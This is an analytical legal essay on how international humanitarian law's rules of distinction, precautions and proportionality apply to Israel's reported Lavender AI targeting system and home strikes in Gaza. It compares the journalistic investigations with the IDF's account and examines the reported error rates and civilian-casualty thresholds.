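# International humanitarian law and Israel's reported Lavender targeting system

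## What was reported about Lavender, what Israel says, and which law applies

Lavender is a software tool that Israeli military intelligence used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have said it scores almost every resident of Gaza by how likely that person is to be a fighter. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes it as a database. Lawyers who discuss it usually class it as an AI decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data or proposes options, including targets, while a human decides. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how armed conflict is fought. It has no special rule for such software. It regulates the people who plan and order attacks, so whether a strike is lawful depends largely on what they knew and checked before approving it.

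### The April 2024 report

The tool became public on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

By their account, the army in earlier wars used the label "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it might bomb at home with civilians nearby. For each one, an officer had to compile evidence of the man's role, his address and contact details, and finally proof that he was at home. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. According to the same account, the army then extended the label to every member of Hamas's military wing.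 This covered tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked.

According to the officers, Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identified characteristics that those people shared, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target, and they changed it. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the army lowered the threshold for attacks on days when it ran out of targets. Four of the six officers supplied the figure of 37,000, which is the number of people Lavender marked, not the number attacked or killed. B. described it as a peak, since the total changed with the threshold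 and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. (The rule of distinction governs the legal significance of the other 10 percent.) The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender's results. Officers no longer had to ask why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

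For supposed junior fighters, the only remaining check on the person was whether the target was male, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said that this check took 20 seconds and was repeated dozens of times a day, and that telling a male voice from a female one does not take long. He also said that permission to bomb was still subject to a separate examination of collateral damage, which included estimating how many other people the bomb would kill. The officers added that the army often struck these men in their family homes, using a tool called Where's Daddy? that alerted operators when a marked person came in. They also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

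Not all six officers were critics. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war nobody has time to build a case against every target, and that one accepts the machine's margin of error. Such testimony is hard to dismiss as motivated by a grudge.

### What others have confirmed

The Guardian published an article at the same time, based on the same witnesses, whose accounts +972 had shared with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The article is therefore not a separate source, but it lends the accounts some support because a second newsroom found the witnesses credible enough to print.

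On 29 December 2024, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a separate investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The score could rise if the person was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Two people said that the IDF used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was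 male.

The score and the male-only check both have support beyond the April report, although the sources are anonymous and nobody outside the two newsrooms can rule out that some of them spoke to both. The numbers are less well supported. The Washington Post gave no total of people marked and no accuracy rate for Lavender. It reported that vetting a recommendation, from Lavender or from a sister tool for buildings called Habsora ("the Gospel"), took between three minutes and five hours. Even three minutes is nine times the 20 seconds B. described. Both accounts may be true of different parts of the IDF. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, refers to a belief that IDF targeting procedures differ across sectors and commanders. The 20-second figure describes checks on junior suspects in the early weeks, and nobody has shown that it held for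 the whole war.

Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the IDF has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but did not confirm any further technical details. The organisation could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence. As far as the public record shows, no outsider has inspected Lavender's code or training data, the sample behind the 90 percent figure, or the file of any strike that began with a Lavender score.

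Some military lawyers think the reliance on unnamed sources should end the discussion. In a comment on an article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, a former US judge advocate named Cox objected that careful scholars should treat such coverage with extreme caution, since readers cannot tell how much the sources knew or what motivated them. His warning is fair, especially about the numbers. But the sources' anonymity has an ordinary explanation. The Washington Post pointed out that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

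### The Israeli account

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IDF denied the story on the evening it appeared. The IDF told the Guardian in writing that it uses no AI to identify militants, and none that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. In a separate statement to +972 Magazine, the military said that auxiliary tools help officers to incriminate targets, and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Four days later an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024).

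The IDF (2024) gave a fuller explanation on 18 June 2024, on a page that it last updated on 19 October 2026 without marking what had changed. It describes a chain of decisions:

1. A trained human analyst identifies the target, under a binding procedure of the Intelligence Directorate.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. An operational commander, who is not one of the analysts, decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals.
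4. Each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm; approval by category is not allowed.

Lavender is used only at the first step. The IDF says that the system organises and connects existing intelligence, that staff regularly update it and verify its data, and that being listed in it cannot by itself make someone a target. On this account, the tool makes mistakes less likely because analysts see more of the relevant material.

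The page summarises the procedure without reproducing its text and gives no figure for how long a review takes. Klaudia Klonowska had pointed to the same gap days earlier in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024). Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support the official account and say the tools are used at a very preliminary stage of targeting. Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, has also said that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets proposed by the tools. However, he told The Washington Post that AI had changed the pace of the work but that he did not think it had changed the quality.

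### Where the accounts meet and part

| Point | The officers | The IDF | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans approve strikes? | Yes, though often as a "rubber stamp" | Yes, a commander decides | Agreement on form |
| Does Lavender predict who is a fighter? | Yes, with a score from 1 to 100 | No; it is a database | Direct conflict |
| Is there a list of people to attack? | Yes, up to 37,000 at its peak | No list of confirmed operatives | Conflict, partly over words |
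| Can its output alone settle who is a target? | Yes for junior men, after the check for sex | No, the procedure forbids it | Practice against rule |
| Must someone examine the intelligence behind it? | Not for junior men in the early weeks | Yes, for every target | Practice against rule |

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), the article Cox objected to, proposed that both sides may be largely right: the IDF describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure after 7 October. That is probably the best reading of the last two rows, but it doesn't fully account for what the officers said. They said that the army itself approved the shorter check, not that a few people cut corners behind their superiors' backs. If so, there was a second set of instructions alongside the published one, and quoting the published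 procedure does not answer the officers' account.

Elliott's reading also leaves the conflict over prediction unresolved, though the evidence on this point leans against the IDF's April denial. In February 2023, fourteen months before the report, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine, adding that humans make the decisions. He said the unit had used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch concluded that it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The technique is positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers label a set of people they believe to be militants, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the program search the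 rest for people who resemble the first group.

The Washington Post calls Lavender an algorithmic program in one place and a database in another. Lavender may be only the database, with a separate program doing the scoring. That would make the IDF's description of Lavender as a database accurate, but not its statement that it uses no system of this kind. The IDF does not repeat that statement in its longer explanation, where it makes the narrower claim that its tools do not select targets autonomously. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also accepts that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons.

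### The rules and where they come from

The fullest written version of the relevant rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

The rule of distinction, set out in Article 48, is that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, which covers objects, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, describes distinction as central to IHL. For Lavender, the issue is whether a score, or a score plus a check that the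 person is male, can establish that someone is a fighter.

Precautions are duties about how to prepare and carry out an attack, and most of them are in Article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The standard therefore depends on time and resources, which is why the dispute over what analysts did matters so much.

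Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates, but they do not set a numerical limit. The test depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the actual death toll, whether high or low, does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

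Israel has never joined the Protocol, so the treaty itself does not bind it. But much of the Protocol reflects customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law, and which binds states regardless of what they have signed. Israel accepts that the core of the rules above is customary. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, its Supreme Court applied distinction, proportionality and the rule on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities as custom. Israel objects mostly to other parts of the Protocol, such as the provisions on irregular fighters. The IDF told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precautions. The argument over Lavender is therefore mainly about what the rules require and what the facts were, and much less about whether the rules bind Israel.

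Which law applies also depends on the type of conflict. IHL separates international armed conflicts, which are between states, from non-international ones, in which at least one side is an armed group. The war in Gaza doesn't fit clearly into either category. Hamas is not a state, but many states recognise Palestine, and many lawyers consider Gaza occupied territory. The Israeli court in 2006 applied the law of international conflict. When judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024, they applied the law of international conflict between Israel and Palestine, and the law of non-international conflict to the fighting between Israel and Hamas.

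Whether the conflict is classified as international or non-international makes little difference to the three basic rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross found in its 2005 study of customary law that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the parties in both kinds of conflict. The classification matters more for targeting, because the law of non-international conflict has no formal status of combatant, and lawyers therefore disagree about which members of an armed group an attacker may target at any time. It also matters more for prosecution, because the International Criminal Court's statute lists a clearly disproportionate attack as a war crime only in international conflicts. The classification could therefore decide whether a commander can face that charge.

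## Distinction: whether a person may be attacked on the strength of a machine's score

The fighters of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad mostly wear no recognisable uniform. An army that wants to bomb one of them at home therefore has to decide what kind of person the law lets it attack, and whether it has good enough reason to believe that this man is one. According to the officers, the army used Lavender's score to answer the second question. The first matters just as much, because an error rate is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as an error.

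### Who counts as a fighter

A person in Gaza can become a lawful target by belonging to an organised armed group or by taking a direct part in hostilities as a civilian. A member of an armed group may be attacked at any time, even in his sleep, but a civilian may be attacked only while he is taking part. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three conditions for direct participation in its 2009 guidance. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side at the other's expense. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that applying these conditions requires a judgement about context and intention that is hard to turn into code, because software finds correlations, not causes.

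Lavender reportedly looked for members of armed groups, and lawyers disagree about who counts as one. Under the ICRC's guidance, a person belongs to an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters and their commanders qualify, but recruiters, fundraisers and cooks remain civilians. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's top lawyer, objected in 2010 that this test favours irregular forces, because an enemy may lawfully attack a cook in a state's army. Watkin would count people who do comparable support work for an armed group as members. The US military's manual also defines membership more broadly than the ICRC does, to include people who are formally or functionally part of the group.

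Even the broader tests cover only the armed wing of Hamas. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, and working in a ministry does not make someone a fighter. The police are a harder case. After the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel argued that Hamas's internal security forces were part of its military, but a UN fact-finding mission rejected that view of the police as a whole.

The officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the army at times defined a Hamas operative so broadly that Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence personnel, who "don't really endanger soldiers". Another officer wondered whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas with all sorts of things but draws no salary from it, or if he used to be a member. Under the ICRC's test the helper is usually a civilian, though a broader test might not treat him as one. The former member should be protected from attack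 under either test, provided he has really left.

### How sure the attacker has to be

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. States have argued about how much doubt triggers this presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it rewrote its manual to instruct commanders to presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information they have indicates otherwise.

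Israel's Supreme Court was at least as demanding in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The court required thoroughly verified information about who the target is and what he does. It placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and called for careful verification when there is doubt.

An attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a lawful target, but does not need to be certain. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, gives this as the usual standard in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He writes that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected participant who is not fighting at that moment takes far more effort. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonable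 person with the attacker's information could have believed. An attacker who kills a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake has therefore not broken the rule of distinction.

### From a legal category to a score

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), Renato Wolf, a lawyer at the University of Queensland, divides the use of such software into stages and asks what could go wrong at each. Wolf uses the April 2024 report as an illustration without vouching for it.

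The first step is *legal qualification*, in which the army decides which class of people it may attack, such as "active members of Hamas's military wing". Wolf sees no sign that Lavender played any substantial role in this step, and supposes that people made the decision as they would have without the software. But whoever later labels the training data also decides, in practice, what a fighter is. If the labels cover a broader class than the lawyers approved, the program will search for that broader class.

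Next the army picks a *method of classification*. Soldiers could judge people as they meet them, analysts could work through files, or software could propose names for analysts to confirm. If the slow method produces fewer false positives (civilians wrongly classified as fighters), choosing it is a precaution, but also a military disadvantage because the same staff get through fewer names. Wolf does not assume that software does worse. The IDF has published no error rate for its older method either, so outsiders cannot compare the two. The older method covered a few dozen senior men, so for most of the people Lavender reportedly marked, the realistic alternative to a fast check was probably to leave them off the list.

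The third stage, the *choice of features*, causes most of the difficulty. Some features themselves make a person targetable, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxy features, which do not make a person targetable but are evidence that he belongs to the group. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targets for belonging to an army and the uniform is excellent evidence that they do. No proxy in Gaza is as reliable, so a program has to combine many weak signals, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.

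Wolf illustrates this with ten invented features. A person who shows all ten might have a 90 percent probability of being a fighter. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70 percent. A feature can also lower the probability. If the person is a woman, it might fall to 0.1 percent.

Someone then has to set the threshold score. In another of Wolf's invented cases, a person who fits the full profile is a fighter with 99 percent certainty, but only half of all fighters fit it, so a threshold that requires the full profile misses the other half. If the army accepts people who show 90 percent of the features, it finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. Better features or better data can ease this trade-off, but no threshold avoids it. If, as B. stated, the army lowered the threshold when it ran out of targets, it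 would have marked more civilians as well as more fighters. Wolf would have a commander work out both effects before making such a change.

At the last of these stages, *classification*, a person confirms or rejects the software's proposed result. The person can judge from the underlying data whether the result seems right, or can apply a test that the software has not applied. The reported check that a target was male is a test of this second kind, and its value depends on how many false positives it catches. The officers said the program sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. Many of those people would be men, and the check would not catch those errors.

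Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, from designing the software to finding the person, because otherwise an attacker could lawfully be careless at one stage and undo the care taken at another. He imagines an air force that studies a factory thoroughly, correctly concludes that it is a military objective, and then bombs from so high up that the pilots hit a similar building. Something close to this happened in 1999, when NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

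Wolf therefore concludes that measuring the rate of false positives is itself a possible precaution, and that the other precautions depend on it. The law requires only feasible precautions, which he reads as those whose humanitarian benefit outweighs their military disadvantage. A commander who does not know the error rate cannot work out the benefit of reducing it. Halving a rate of two in ten would spare many more civilians than halving a rate of one in a hundred. The benefit also depends on how many people are marked. If a list had 37,000 people on it and one in ten were marked wrongly, halving the error rate would take 1,850 civilians off the list.

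### What "90 percent accurate" could mean

The 90 percent accuracy figure reportedly comes from the army's own check of a sample. But people use the word "accurate" for two quantities that differ greatly here. The figures below are an illustration, not a count of people attacked.

| | 90 percent of marked people are fighters | The tool is right about 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians |
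|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 37,000 people marked | 2.3 million residents, of whom 40,000 are fighters |
| Fighters marked | 33,300 | 36,000 |
| Civilians marked | 3,700 | 226,000 |
| Total marked | 37,000 | 262,000 |
| Share of marked people who are fighters | 90 percent | about 14 percent |

The assumed 40,000 fighters are consistent with the Lieber Institute article's estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 members in Hamas's brigades and a few thousand more in Islamic Jihad. The figures in the second column are so bad because civilians outnumber fighters by more than fifty to one, so even a small share of civilians is a very large group. Leaving out women and children only partly helps. The same tool would mark about 92,000 of roughly 600,000 adult men, and 39 percent of those marked would be fighters.

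The first reading fits the report much better. The staff sampled people whom the program had already marked, which shows what share of the marked people were marked correctly. Ynetnews, relaying the Guardian's account of the same witnesses, also describes random sampling. And the list reportedly peaked at 37,000 people, far below 262,000. To get the first column's result, the program must have wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600. That is hard to achieve with a method based on phone habits and social ties, and even an error rate of one civilian in 100 would put more than 22,000 civilians on the list.

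Andersin does the same multiplication, assumes that the army attacked everyone on the list, and concludes that 3,700 people "were unlawfully targeted". That goes too far. Nobody knows how many of them the army attacked, and the legality of a mistaken strike on a civilian depends on what the attacker knew and checked, so the mistake alone does not make it unlawful.

The number 3,700 may also be too low. Sampling error is the smallest problem, since with 300 people in the sample it would shift the result by only three or four percentage points. A bigger problem is that the army took the sample about two weeks into the war and then kept changing the threshold and the definition of an operative. The peak of 37,000 may come from a day when both were looser than at the time of the check, in which case the 10 percent figure would not apply to it.

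The system's input features may also have become less informative over time. Human Rights Watch recounts that on 13 October 2023 the army told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes. After that, a recent change of address was very weak evidence that someone was a fighter. One of the officers made the same point about phones, which people in Gaza constantly lose, swap and give away in wartime. An error rate measured in October might not have held in December, so Wolf's precaution makes sense only if the army repeats the measurement.

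The most serious problem is that the checkers may have counted civilians as correct identifications. According to +972 Magazine, they tested whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, although elsewhere the article treats the 10 percent marked as errors as people outside the military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The program would then have learned to recognise the communications of people who do civilian jobs. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct result. Legally, that result is a false positive, and a check based on this definition could not detect it. The number of such cases is unknown.

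Andersin raises a related concern, quoting an assessment of the 2021 fighting in Gaza that said the IDF lacked data for training its algorithms on what is *not* a target. The army had two years to fix that before the war. But positive-unlabelled learning, the technique a Unit 8200 officer described in 2023, can also be trained without examples of confirmed civilians.

### Whether such tools make errors more or less likely

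Human Rights Watch objects to the technique itself, arguing that scoring a whole population reverses the presumption of civilian status and that the algorithm's criteria for suspicion come from patterns in data, not from IHL. It calls positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for informing decisions about who is a lawful target. It also fears that Israel's broad legal definitions of terrorism could shape the training labels, noting that in the West Bank the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations. El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, similarly argues that pattern-matching software is badly suited to legal judgements that depend on context and values, and that it influences those judgements by filtering and ranking what people see.

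Some of these criticisms would also apply to targeting without a machine, since an analyst with a paper file reasons from proxies too, as does a soldier who sees a uniform. IHL does not forbid an army to suspect people, or to use statistics in doing so. The presumption of civilian status governs the decision to attack, so an army breaks it by treating suspicion as proof. The legal conclusion Human Rights Watch reaches is narrower than its technical criticism. The organization finds a violation if forces act on the output without enough scrutiny or any additional information, and civilians come to harm as a result.

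Schmitt defends these tools in a Lieber Institute article. Modern armies collect more intelligence than people can read, and Schmitt says that overlooked or misrouted information can contribute significantly to targeting errors. Software that gathers everything known about a person gives the analyst a fuller and more current picture and leaves more time for judgement. Schmitt concludes that failing to use such a system would, in certain circumstances, arguably breach the duty to take feasible precautions. The argument is sound, though limited. If a search would find an army's own file showing that a man is an ambulance driver, the duty to verify surely requires that search.

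Andersin accepts the same logic for facial recognition, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. An army that has the technology may even have to use it to confirm that the man in view is the one it is looking for. But recognizing a man's face does not establish that he is a fighter. Matches can also be wrong. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, a search through 200,000 people would wrongly pick out 200 of them (Andersin's article mistakenly gives 2,000). She expects worse results with dust, poor light or bad angles, and cites an Israeli officer who said the technology had at times flagged civilians as wanted militants. It is not publicly known whether Lavender uses facial recognition data.

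Schmitt and the critics are largely describing different tools. Schmitt, who says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses Lavender, describes a "smart database" with no predictive function. In his example, an analyst already has an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack and looks up the caller. The officers instead described searching the whole population for suspects.

The same software can have very different error rates depending on whether it is used to check an existing suspect or to screen the population. Suppose again that a tool is right about 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians. If, based on an intercept, there is already a 50 percent chance that a man is a fighter, a positive result from the tool raises that to 90 percent, provided the intercept was not among the data behind the score. For a resident picked at random, the same result raises the chance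 to only 14 percent. Because independent evidence makes this difference, The Washington Post's report that the army relaxed its rules on corroborating a score matters more for distinction than the name of the software.

If the IDF's account is accurate, Schmitt's argument mostly succeeds. If a Lavender entry only prompts an analyst to investigate, and the analyst then builds a case from independent sources, the score itself breaks no rule and may well prevent mistakes. The argument does not justify the practice the officers described, and Schmitt does not claim that it does. He calls reports that analysts accept the output without further assessment "especially troubling". By his own standard, verifying a target such as a supposed junior member asleep at home also takes far greater effort. Elliott writes that if the profile were as coarse as "fighting-age man connected to somebody in Hamas",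 killing on that output alone would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". Nobody outside the army knows how coarse the real profile was.

### Whether the law tolerates a rate of error

No IHL treaty sets a permitted percentage of mistaken targets, and international judges have been wary of inventing such numbers. In 2011 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal judged Croatian shelling by whether shells had landed within 200 metres of a military objective. The appeals chamber rejected that standard the next year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from.

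The law requires grounds for attacking the particular man, and an average accuracy rate doesn't supply them. One of the officers gave +972 Magazine a statistical rationale for the reported practice, saying staff could act on a name they were unsure of because "statistically it's fine". Every army makes mistakes about identity, and a system that is right 90 percent of the time might make fewer than a tired analyst. But some people on the list will have scored far above the threshold and others only just over it, which in Wolf's invented example could be the difference between 90 percent and 70. An officer who sees only that a man is on the list cannot tell how far above the threshold he scored.

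The defence of reasonable mistake is also weak for an army that knows it has wrongly marked one in ten of the people on its list and has stopped looking for the errors. B. said that staff made fuller checks at first, which suggests such checks were practicable for at least some of the names, though another officer thought junior suspects were not worth the manpower. If the officers' account is right, the army probably breached the duty to verify whenever it attacked a man on his score and sex alone while a further check was feasible. This holds whether the true error rate was 5 percent or 30 percent.

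Calling the whole method indiscriminate is a more serious charge and harder to prove. Article 51 forbids methods of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective and so strike fighters and civilians without distinction. Wolf thinks that classification by proxy features may fall under this ban if its false positive rate is extremely high and the human operators do not correct it, but he gives no figure. Some lawyers would reject even that, because the bomb is still aimed at a chosen person and the mistake is in identifying him. Wolf is probably right, since a precise bomb does not make up for a method that cannot tell fighters from civilians. If 86 percent of the people a tool marked were civilians, as in the second column of the table, the method would surely be indiscriminate if the army relied on the tool's output to attack. At 10 percent, the charge would be difficult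 to sustain on the error rate alone.

El Johari sees no indication that the army has adequately and continually reviewed the legality of Lavender or of how its staff use it. Such a review could set a limit in advance and test the tool against it whenever the threshold or training data changed. States do not have to publish these reviews, so the absence of a published one proves little either way. The army's sample of several hundred people, along with the grading criteria and the threshold in force at the time, would be much more informative.

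## Proportionality and precautions in strikes on family homes

Even if the man Lavender marked is a fighter and a lawful target, his wife, his children and the neighbours upstairs are still civilians. A strike that kills some of them along with him may be proportionate, but even a proportionate strike breaks the law if using a smaller bomb or striking later was feasible and would have spared the family.

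### From a name to a house

According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Israeli surveillance could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family home. Programs such as Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of people at once, and an officer who received an alert marked the house for bombing. The first people tracked were several thousand members of Hamas's commando force, its anti-tank crews and people who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later, one officer said, the army added everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

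The strikes usually came at night. An officer identified as A. said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because that was easier, and several officers said there was no military activity in these houses. Three said the army killed junior men only with unguided bombs, to save expensive ones. It did not strike such a man if he lived in a high-rise, because that would have required a more precise and expensive weapon.

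The army reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior operative, but the limit changed. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of pre-war residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate. The army also did not always confirm that the target was still there. In one case it located a man at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building.

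The officers' accounts differ on how long the mass bombing of junior men lasted. One officer, called E., said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. The army reportedly approved general reliance on Lavender's lists at about the same time. If E. is right, many of these strikes came before that approval, and Lavender mattered less to them than the April report suggests.

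### What The New York Times found

The best check on these claims is a December 2024 New York Times investigation. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley et al. (2024) reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They report that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could sometimes risk up to five, and the limit rarely reached ten.

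| Point | +972 Magazine | Kingsley |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians at risk per junior fighter | Up to 15 or 20 | Up to 20 |
| Later changes | Down to five after a week, then up again | From 5 November, special permission needed above ten if the fighter posed no imminent threat |
| Senior commanders | More than 100, several times | More than 100, on a few occasions, with approval from senior generals or politicians |
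| Estimate of occupants | Pre-war residents, less the share who had fled | The same, using phone activity in 620 sectors |
| Delay before the strike | Seven hours in one case | Often hours; seven in one case |
| Reason for unguided bombs | Saving expensive bombs | Guidance kits running low by November |

The two investigations agree closely on the ceiling of 20, and the newspaper confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content, so the figure no longer depends only on the recollections of two unnamed witnesses. The temporary limit of five that B. described has no such confirmation. The order also applied well beyond the people Lavender listed, to ammunition stores, tunnel entrances and money changers suspected of handling Hamas funds.

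Kingsley also describes an order of 8 October that let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called the limit precautionary, and the army removed it two days later.

Sixteen soldiers and officials told the newspaper about databases, including Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Three officers said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation that a man was a militant. Other units waited until they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. The military denied that relying on the listing was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

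The IDF says that officers assess each strike individually. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that a "clear majority" of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs accurate too. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said they stayed within the law.

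The statement about guided bombs may well be true. A US intelligence estimate from December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45 percent, but an overall share does not show which bombs fell on junior men's houses. Accuracy also does little to protect people in the same building as the target, whose safety depends more on the size of the bomb and the hour of the strike. In October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and, by his brother's count, 20 relatives.

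### Can a preset number do the work of a judgement?

The law sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths, so proportionality depends on whether the expected harm is "excessive". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) interprets this as a significant imbalance between expected harm and anticipated advantage, as a reasonable attacker would see it beforehand. One officer said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. A resident recalled rescuers recovering around 50 bodies on the first day. If the officer is right, lawyers should judge the strike by the 300 deaths authorised, even if the final toll was far lower.

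The objection to a preset allowance for civilian deaths is that it fixes the acceptable harm without considering the military advantage of each strike. As Just Security's *The Problem of Proportionality* explains, the harm an attacker may accept depends on the advantage expected. Killing a man who fires anti-tank missiles offers a different advantage from killing one who guards a storeroom, yet the officers said the same number applied to all junior suspects, whatever their importance, without weighing each case. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), conclude that such allowances make violations of proportionality or precautions seem likely, though they decline to judge any particular attack.

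JINSA, a Washington think tank, replies that a casualty threshold is not a quota and does not show whether an attack is proportionate. A strike below the limit may still be unlawful. The threshold determines who may approve a strike, and officers must still assess whether each one is proportionate. Mark Lattimer, writing in Lawfare in 2023, traced such thresholds to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States and its allies needed rules that commanders could apply under stress. A US general told an interviewer that in the campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

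JINSA is right that the law allows an army to use a ceiling on expected civilian casualties to decide who must approve a strike. For each strike below the ceiling, the army must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage. B. complained that the limit of five made attacks difficult because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it", which sounds as if officers decided which strikes went ahead by the number alone. The ceiling broke no rule if the IDF's account is correct. If the officers' account is correct, the army breached its duty to assess each attack, even where a proper assessment would have allowed the strike.

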